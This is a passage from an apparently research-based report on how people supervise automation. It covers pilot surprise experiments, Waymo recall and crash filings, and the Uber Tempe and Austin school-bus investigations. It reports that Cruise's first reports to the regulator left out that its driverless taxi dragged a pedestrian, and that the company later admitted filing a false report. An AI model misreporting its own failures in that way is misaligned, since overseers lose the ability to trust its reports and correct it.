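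In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, Landman and her colleagues misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, which shows the true angle. The false expectation led people to misread the instrument and steer the wrong way. Most corrected themselves, but a few took a very long time.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

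The frame model predicts that people will handle the same emergency worse when it contradicts their expectations. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. The pilots first learned and practised a procedure for recovering from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift.

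Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. For the expected stall, the researchers announced that it would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they told the pilot that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked him to look away from his instruments and rate how sick he felt, and then triggered the stall. Half the pilots had the expected stall first.

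| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met the standard, stall expected | Pilots who met the standard, stall unexpected | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Push the nose down before anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Keep the nose down enough to end the stall cleanly | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

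The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. No pilot met more of the standards in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, and the average time to the first control input rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

Part of that delay came from making the pilots look away, so surprise doesn't explain the full two seconds. Looking away is a weaker explanation for the errors in procedure, because the pilots kept making them after they had started to respond. Stress doesn't seem to explain them either. The pilots rated the unexpected stall much more surprising than the expected one (8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4) and more startling (4.3 compared with 1.2), but their anxiety ratings and heart rates did not differ reliably between the two.

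All of the pilots recovered safely both times. Many also fell short when they knew the stall was coming, which suggests that the training was too brief to make them proficient. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that surprise might affect fully proficient pilots less.

### Is startle or surprise the bigger problem?

A newer experiment seems to point the other way. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while listening to spoken digits and clicking a button once for odd digits and twice for even ones. The delay in their answers, compared with a test on the runway, indicated how much mental capacity the flying left them. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows six of the eight scenarios.

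| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Delay | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | −30 points |
| Cargo breaks loose | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s | −13 points |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | −10 points |
| Main display goes blank | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | −2 points |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | −5 points |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | −2 points |

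Chen and colleagues adjusted for differences between scenarios and between pilots, and found that each extra point of startle was associated with a further delay of 49 milliseconds. The estimate for surprise was 2 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero. Neither startle nor surprise was reliably related to accuracy.

Moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would slow pilots by only about a fifth of a second. Lightning startled pilots most but slowed them no more than a normal take-off did. The engine failure, which they had to correct by hand, slowed them most. Pilots also rated startle after each scenario, so those who had struggled may have remembered the event as more startling.

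The two experiments also measured different things. Classifying a digit takes spare attention, but a pilot could do it promptly while completely misunderstanding what has gone wrong with the aircraft. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much reframing. Their result is some evidence that startle briefly reduces mental capacity, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people carry out a known procedure less well when an emergency is unexpected.

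### Training people for surprise

If surprise is mainly a problem of finding a new frame, practising that might help. Landman's thesis reports an experiment in which two groups of ten pilots practised flying with uneven engine thrust. One group met varied problems, in mixed order and without warning. The other group's conditions were similar from one exercise to the next, related exercises were grouped together, and the pilots knew what was coming. When both groups later faced an unfamiliar problem, the first group made more use of what they had learned to land successfully.

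This is more encouraging than the probe trials for rare targets, which mainly helped people find the kinds of target they had practised on. The tasks were different, though, since the pilots knew they had a problem to solve, while the searchers had to notice the target.

Another approach is to teach people a short routine for any surprising event. The EASA study trained forty KLM pilots to sit back, breathe deeply and check on their colleague, then to call out what they observed before interpreting it, and only then to decide. Instructors scored 19 of the pilots before any training and after all of it. The share who called out their observations rose from 42% to 84%, and the share who checked on their colleague from 21% to 68%. The share who stayed calm and avoided sudden actions fell from 89% to 79%, a difference of only two pilots.

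These results mostly show that pilots did what the instructors had just taught them. The study had no untrained group for comparison. Pilots faced an electrical failure in the test before training and a lightning strike in the one after it, so the scores also reflect different emergencies. Most scenarios ended before the pilots had finished making decisions. Some of the habits were already fading by the end of the session. Deep breathing dropped from 71% after the classroom training to 50% after the simulator training.

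A better-controlled trial found both a benefit and a drawback. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (2020), Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues taught 12 pilots a routine called COOL (calm down, observe, outline the problem, lead). Another 12 practised the same flights without it. All 24 then dealt with a jammed flap, shifting cargo, a false stall alarm and a faulty airspeed indicator. The table shows the average share of the researchers' criteria that each group met.

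| | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who used COOL planned better, for instance by climbing higher to leave more room for error, but they were worse at controlling the aircraft in the first moments. When the cargo shifted and the nose pitched up, at least five of the 12 began calling out their instruments before they had lowered it, although the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first. Being in a trial of the procedure may have made them too eager to use it.

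The routine didn't help pilots find the right explanation, even though that was one of its purposes. Nobody in either group realized that cargo had moved. The better decisions probably came from taking a broader view of the situation and allowing more margin, which a person can do without knowing what is wrong.

An airline's own method, which asked overwhelmed pilots to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague, fared worse. Landman reports that very few pilots used it in the surprise scenario that followed, and that pilots generally didn't like it. Even popular methods may get less use outside the simulator. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024) mentions anecdotal reports that pilots don't use such methods in full during real flights.

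For people supervising cars, these trials support rehearsing varied, unannounced failures over teaching a calming routine. A driver in a moving car should brake or steer before using COOL, though a remote assistant whose vehicle has already stopped might have time for it.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung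 Aust, 2020), a Volvo Cars presentation, gives the same split of 21 drivers who crashed and 55 who did not.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation, arguing that drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. In the gorilla experiment, by contrast, radiologists looked at the gorilla without seeing it. A driver might reasonably decide that hitting a garbage bag is safer than swerving, but that wouldn't explain why anyone drove into a stationary car.

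The finding fits a broader account of driving in *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017), which treats driving as a continual attempt to minimize prediction errors, the differences between what the brain predicts and what the senses detect. On this view, a driver's response time depends on both when the obstacle becomes visible and how quickly events contradict her predictions.

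We can illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a driver starts with a probability p that the car will fail to avoid an obstacle. As the car approaches without slowing, evidence of a failure builds up at a rate of k units a second, measured in log-odds. If she brakes once she thinks failure is more likely than not, her response time is

t = ln[(1 − p)/p] / k

With k = 3, a driver who expects one failure in ten obstacles brakes after 0.7 seconds, while one who expects one in a thousand brakes after 2.3 seconds. At 70 km/h, the second driver travels about 30 metres further before braking, although both see the same obstacle.

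She could compensate by braking on a weaker suspicion. If she braked at a 5% chance of failure, the delay would fall to about 1.3 seconds, but she would have more false alarms. Even without compensating, she will probably have fewer crashes than the other driver if her car fails a hundred times less often, although she will catch a smaller share of its failures.

The model may also explain why reminders to watch the road had limited success. Reminders make sure that the driver sees the evidence, but they don't change what she expects the car to do. Explicit instructions should change her expectations, but half an hour of faultless driving by the car may outweigh the instructions.

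### When the event that defeats the machine surprises its supervisor

A perception network has nothing like this time course. The table compares it with a person's, using the experiments above.

| | Person | Perception network |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Startle within 10–20 ms, if the stimulus is intense | No reflex |
| Response to something unexpected | Slower: 4.1 s for an unexpected stall, 2.0 s for an expected one | Normally takes as long as for any other image |
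| Effect on what follows | Up to a minute of poorer information processing in some studies | None from stress |
| Sign of trouble | Surprise, which prompts the person to look again | Only what engineers have built in, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector |

The network's steadiness is an advantage when its labels are right, but after a wrong label it can give the next image the same one just as quickly. Surprise slows people down, but it also makes them stop and look for an explanation. When a network confidently labels an airplane "cat", nothing comparable triggers a second check.

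The supervisor therefore has to do the checking, often when it is difficult. Landman points out that the situations automation can't handle are typically unforeseen and complex. They may arise after the pilot has had little to do for a long time, and it may be hard to see what the automation is doing or why.

Suppose a supervisor corrects 90% of the machine's failures in ordinary situations but only 50% in situations that surprise her. Suppose also that 2% of situations surprise her. If testers insert failures at random, she will correct 89% of them. If half of the machine's real failures happen in surprising situations, she will correct only 70%. The test would have missed the covariance between the machine's failures and her own, the same kind of covariance that makes separately written programs fail together.

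A supervisor who understands a scene perfectly well may still be surprised when the machine fails in it, because she expected the machine to interpret it correctly too. The drivers on the test track understood the stationary car and had to explain only their own car's behaviour. That explanation is probably easier to find, since "the car hasn't detected the obstacle" is simple, and braking is the right response. A supervisor who has also misread the scene first has to work out what the object is or what the cones mean. Surprises should therefore be easier to handle when the supervisor's errors differ from the machine's, although none of these experiments compared the two cases directly.

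Most surprises of this sort in aviation end harmlessly. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) cites a survey of 200 airline pilots, who reported about three cases a year in which the automation did something they didn't expect. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% did not put the aircraft in an undesired state and 1% led to consequential damage. But drivers in traffic don't have the minutes that a pilot at cruising altitude often has to work out what is happening.

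A warning from the machine could turn an unexpected failure into an expected one. The stall experiment suggests that this would help, but those pilots knew exactly what was coming minutes ahead. A "take over" alert a second before a collision gives the driver much less time and information, and it might startle her. The machine must also detect its own failure to give a warning, and it is least likely to do so when it is wrong but highly confident.

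### What simulators leave out

Pilots who enter a flight simulator for research expect something to happen. Landman and colleagues could mislead pilots about what would happen and when, but could not make them believe that nothing would. Participants also know that they can't be hurt, and researchers can't ethically convince them otherwise. Expecting an event and knowing they are safe should both make pilots' startle and surprise weaker than in a real emergency. Chen and colleagues say that the startle in their experiment was probably milder than pilots would feel in the air.

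Researchers try to compensate by adding distractions, time pressure or several faults at once. This can exaggerate people's difficulties, so we can't assume that real performance is always worse than in the simulator. The difference in pilots' performance between expected and unexpected stalls is more reliable than the number of pilots who got each step right.

A surprise also works only once or twice on the same person, so each experiment yields few measurements per participant. With 10 or 12 people in a group, a few unusual individuals can change the result. Another problem is that training trials often test people on the day of the training, when the lesson is fresh.

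The test-track study is closer to ordinary driving because it used a real car, but its drivers had only 30 minutes to learn to trust the automation. Owners may drive for months without a failure. Under the simple model above, that would make them slower to respond when one happens, unless they also heard about other people's crashes or saw the car make smaller mistakes.

Reports from real flights avoid these problems but have their own. The EASA study describes an analysis by Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch of several hundred reported events involving something unexpected. They judged that the unexpected event had made matters worse in 72% of the accidents and in 71% of the flights that otherwise continued normally. Most harmless surprises probably never led to a report. The reports show that surprise is common in real flights, but we can't use them to estimate how often it turns a manageable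 problem into an accident.

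## Recall and crash reports: what automated vehicles misread

Official reports are the main public evidence of what automated vehicles' perception systems misread outside the laboratory. Like pilots' reports from real flights, they describe failures that were not part of an experiment, but they include only failures that somebody noticed.

### Who writes the reports

A US recall usually begins with the manufacturer. Once a company decides that its product has a safety defect, it has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The report covers the number of vehicles involved, the share that have the defect, the risk, the cause, a chronology and the remedy. The company writes the report, but NHTSA publishes it under its own name.

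NHTSA checks whether the report is complete. When Waymo reported its flooded-road fault before it had a permanent remedy, NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report. But a complete report may still contain little explanation. Waymo left the box for the cause empty in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. It described a cause elsewhere in the school-bus filing, but never explained why its car kept going towards the flood.

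Crashes come under a separate rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. As amended in June 2025, it gives companies five days to report a serious crash if driving automation was on at the time or shortly before. Serious crashes include those where someone dies or goes to hospital, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28.

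The order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to file a crash report if its driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of a news report, and then had to ask Waymo for more information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The regulator therefore depends on the company for many of its facts, even when it is investigating that company.

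### A pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's software had located the woman at the side of the vehicle and wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. The car's response, moving out of traffic, would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. A missed detection also contributed. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs while the car was dragging her, but the software did not classify or track them.

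An attentive driver might also have hit the woman, because she landed in front of the taxi with little warning. But Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known that there was an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A person who sees a pedestrian disappear in front of the hood knows that she must still be nearby. Real drivers don't always behave like attentive ones, however, and the person who hit her first fled.

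### School buses that wanted to move

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo vehicle approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing close to the children.

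Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its account amounts to this sequence:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
3. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, it sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
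4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the stop arm was still out.

The car predicted wrongly and then acted wrongly. It had evidently recognized the bus well enough to yield to it, so an image-recognition test might have found no error.

An attentive driver is unlikely to make this mistake, because she knows that a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children. But people often pass stopped school buses. In a 2019 survey by an association of state school-transport directors, about 131,000 bus drivers in 39 states counted roughly 95,000 illegal passes in one day. Distraction, impatience and ignorance of the law probably explain most of these. People and Waymo's cars therefore broke the same law for different reasons, and a supervisor who wouldn't have made the car's mistake could have told it to stay stopped.

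Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, and said it believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes. The district told NHTSA that five incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining the Austin incidents, including one on January 12, 2026.

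On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the software update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

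The update could have fixed most of the problem even if most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If 40 of every 100 incidents came before the update and 60 after it, the rate would have fallen from about 4.4 a week to 1.7, even though Waymo's fleet had grown. The update can't have fixed the whole problem unless the later incidents had other causes, which is one of the things NHTSA wants to find out.

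### Water and cones

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected the water but only slowed down, which is the wrong action described in the background section.

An attentive person could easily have done the same. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of flood-related drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous floodwater. Many of these drivers presumably see the water but misjudge its depth or force. Of all the failures in the recalls, people are most likely to share this one, so a supervisor is least likely to correct it. Waymo's interim remedy kept cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, so neither the car nor a person had to judge the water.

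Closed freeway lanes have been harder to handle. The table combines Waymo's amended filing to NHTSA with press accounts of its later recall (26E086) in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
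| May 18 | 7 in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated its software between June 16 and 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated its software on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Stopped all freeway driving, after California had banned it there |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the repeated entries into closed lanes an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were there.

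The kind of failure seems to have varied. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs for closed ramps because they either missed the signs or mislabeled them. In the Bay Area, the failure may also have been a wrong action, since Waymo's account used "and/or". Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn fault in which the cars both failed to recognize closed lanes properly and failed to avoid them. Each remedy may have fixed the cases engineers knew about without covering the next arrangement of signs and cones.

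People do drive into work zones, especially when drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but an attentive driver would rarely pass between cones and then speed up. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recognized the construction lane as the car accelerated along it. He said the car reached 70 mph and nobody was answering his calls (The Washington Times, 2026). He was right where the car was wrong, which is the ideal case of complementary errors, but he had no way to stop the car.

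### Officers who give instructions

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November 2026, over how its vehicles respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the update on November 6.

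The car had initially recognized the officer's signal to wait. Presumably its software stopped applying the instruction when it briefly failed to detect the officer, and this led to the wrong action. An attentive driver would remember the instruction, just as she would remember a pedestrian who had vanished in front of her car. Both failures involved something that still mattered after it had gone out of view. The recognition experiments can't test for this because they show single images briefly.

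Another Waymo vehicle tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. We can't tell whether it mislabelled the police car, mispredicted what it would do, or got both right but chose the wrong action.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers first meeting such a roadblock after moving to California. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. One driver's memory isn't much evidence, but it is an example of someone responding correctly to a situation he couldn't identify. A flashing police car is familiar enough to suggest caution even when its movements make no sense. If remote assistants reason the same way, they may handle some scenes they can't identify.

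### One fault in thousands of cars

In each of the three filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, meaning that every car was running software that could fail, not that every car had failed. Five vehicles entered closed freeway zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another.

Human drivers don't share software, and their lapses are more scattered. Suppose 100 vehicles pass each of many lane closures, and the average chance of a vehicle entering the closed lane is 1%. In the first column, drivers fail independently, while in the second, the cars are exact copies that either all misread a closure or all read it correctly.

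| | Independent drivers (φ = 0) | Identical cars (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per closure | 1 | 1 |
| Closures with at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Closures with five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Failures at a closure that defeats the software | Does not apply | 100 |

The long-run error rate is the same in both columns, but the second is much harder for a team of remote assistants to plan for. In that column, long periods without failures alternate with a hundred failures at once, which would overwhelm a team sized for the average workload.

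Real fleets fall somewhere between the two. Waymo's cars run the same software but encounter the cones in different traffic and from different angles. The filings don't give the number of cars that passed the same closures without trouble, which is needed to calculate φ. Human drivers aren't fully independent either. A badly marked closure confuses many of them, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave about separately written programs, and some will follow the car in front.

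Shared software can also change suddenly. Waymo's feature for keeping its cars out of the way of priority vehicles had caused no known trouble with school buses until the August 2025 release changed the predictions it relied on. Anyone who had learned by July how the cars behaved around school buses would have been wrong by late September, with no sign of the change.

The same property makes faults quicker to remove. Waymo's safety committee decided on October 30, 2025 to release the school-bus update outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by November 17. No one could correct a bad habit in every human driver that quickly. But the later incidents show that confirming an update works is harder than installing it on every car.

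### Crash rates

Most of these incidents hurt nobody, and they don't show that automated cars crash more often than people do. The available comparisons suggest the opposite. In December 2025, Waymo said it had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers mentions a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

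In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January of that year, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier found about 90% fewer liability claims for injuries over 25 million miles.

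Waymo took part in all of this research, but the differences seem too large to come entirely from favourable assumptions. A more important limitation is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or texting, so a car can have a far better record than that average and still make mistakes that an attentive driver wouldn't. Waymo also did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so the 2025 comparison is almost no help in judging how its cars handle closed freeway lanes.

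Automated cars can crash less often than human drivers and still make errors that people would not. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 serious crashes and automated cars have five, four of them of a kind no attentive person would cause. The automated cars would have 95% fewer serious crashes, although most of their crashes would look inexcusable. The total matters most to a passenger, but the four strange crashes may be the ones worth studying for a supervisor, because an attentive supervisor would be most likely to see what the car had missed in those cases.

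Crash rates also leave out near misses and violations. Waymo told NHTSA that the school-bus fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect people as they passed the buses. This is only partly reassuring, because even 30 passes of stopped buses without a collision would not by themselves rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision risk of nearly 10% per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, given how rarely the cars hit pedestrians elsewhere.

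### Missing denominators

To compare Waymo with human drivers at school buses, we would want the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. Neither the filings nor the survey of bus drivers provides this rate. Miles driven are a poor substitute for encounters, as a rough calculation shows.

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. The company knew of 12 citations for the school-bus fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. The bus drivers' survey produced an estimate of 17 million illegal passes in a school year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which works out to one pass for every 190,000 miles. By this comparison, Waymo appears to be about six times better.

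But the survey counted every pass that a bus driver saw, whereas Waymo counted only citations. The Austin district alone had documented more passes than there were citations in Waymo's filing. The national mileage also includes long highway trips where there are no school buses, while Waymo's cars mostly drive in cities. The first difference makes Waymo look better and the second makes it look worse, both by unknown amounts, and there is no good reason to think they cancel out. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the company left those rates out of the filing.

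The known cases may also be unrepresentative. A driverless car going around a school bus makes the local news, and one such story prompted a federal investigation. Most of the 95,000 passes by human drivers in a single day left no record beyond a tally. Errors that look bizarre are therefore more likely to reach a regulator than ordinary ones, so a list of recalls will probably make automated cars' errors seem less like human errors than they are.

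Companies also have reasons to word accounts of their faults carefully, and sometimes they give false ones. In its first reports to NHTSA, Cruise left out that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian. The company later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Nothing suggests that Waymo has done anything similar, but when it writes that a car was "inappropriately prioritizing" one hazard over another, outsiders have no recordings to check whether the car had recognized the cones.

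A better comparison would put people and the software into the same encounters. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo compared its car with a model of an attentive human driver. It said its car had braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and estimated that the human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo built the model and chose to publish the result, so this is weak evidence about its cars in general. If it made similar comparisons for school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes, using recordings and real drivers, it could measure which of these errors people share.

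## Incident investigations: vehicles under human supervision

Most of the cars in the recall reports had nobody in a position to correct them, but three better-documented cases involved people who were. A test operator was behind the wheel in Tempe, Arizona, a remote assistant answered a car's query in Austin, and a team of assistants in San Francisco received more queries than they could answer.

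### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognized

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, using data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

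| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Not yet detected | None | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Has a clear line of sight, but is looking down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Looking down |
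| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Hears an alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Turns the wheel |

The software detected the woman in time and tracked her until the car hit her. It failed at the later processing steps, starting with classification.

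Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Each label except "other" came with a typical goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software could treat a relabelled object as stationary even though the woman had been walking the whole time. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the next lane instead of across it.

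If the software had kept labelling her a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even though its designers had not made crossing the road a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions and allow for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognized her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

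### One second without braking

The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 g (7 m/s²). The software then held back its emergency response for one second.

Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, to keep its cars from braking violently for hazards that didn't exist. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car didn't alert her that the pause had begun. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as it did in Tempe.

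In signal detection terms, Uber had chosen a strict criterion for emergency braking. A strict criterion does little harm if somebody else reliably catches the misses, and Uber was counting on the operator to do so. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had braked at 0.71 g as soon as it recognized the emergency, instead of pausing, it would have hit the woman at under 20 mph rather than 39. The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

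The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

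### An operator who was looking away

Nothing suggests that the operator would have misread the scene. She had a clear line of sight to the woman for the last 5.6 seconds. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver might not have noticed the woman while the car was rounding the curve, but would still have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber's operators had also trained with motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and they told investigators they routinely encountered real jaywalkers.

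If testers had shown the operator and the software the same scenes of people crossing mid-block, she would probably have judged many correctly that the software got wrong, so their error correlation (φ) could have been low. But φ measured this way assumes that both judges look at every case. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

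About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. If she had responded as quickly to an alert 5.2 seconds before impact, when the laser sensor first detected an unknown object, she would have had just enough time to stop, but an alert one second later would have been too late. However, alerting operators to every unknown object would cause so many false alarms that they might learn to ignore the alerts.

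The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing factor. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. This fits the research on vigilance, though she was streaming a show, which is more deliberate than letting her mind wander.

About five months before the crash, Uber had removed another check by cutting the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. They had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule in the previous year. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and added a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

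### Austin: a correct stop and a wrong answer

The Austin case nearly reverses the one in Tempe, because the car initially did the right thing and a person's advice preceded the error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026:

1. A school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of a street with two lanes each way and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.
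2. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
6. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

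Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt. The incident happened about two months after Waymo finished the software update described in its school-bus recall.

The public record doesn't include the software's labels. The software had at least enough evidence to stop the car, but was uncertain enough to send a question to a person. As in the invented example of the horse and rider, the person may have overruled a machine that was right, although here the software had requested an answer, not given one.

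### What could explain the "No"

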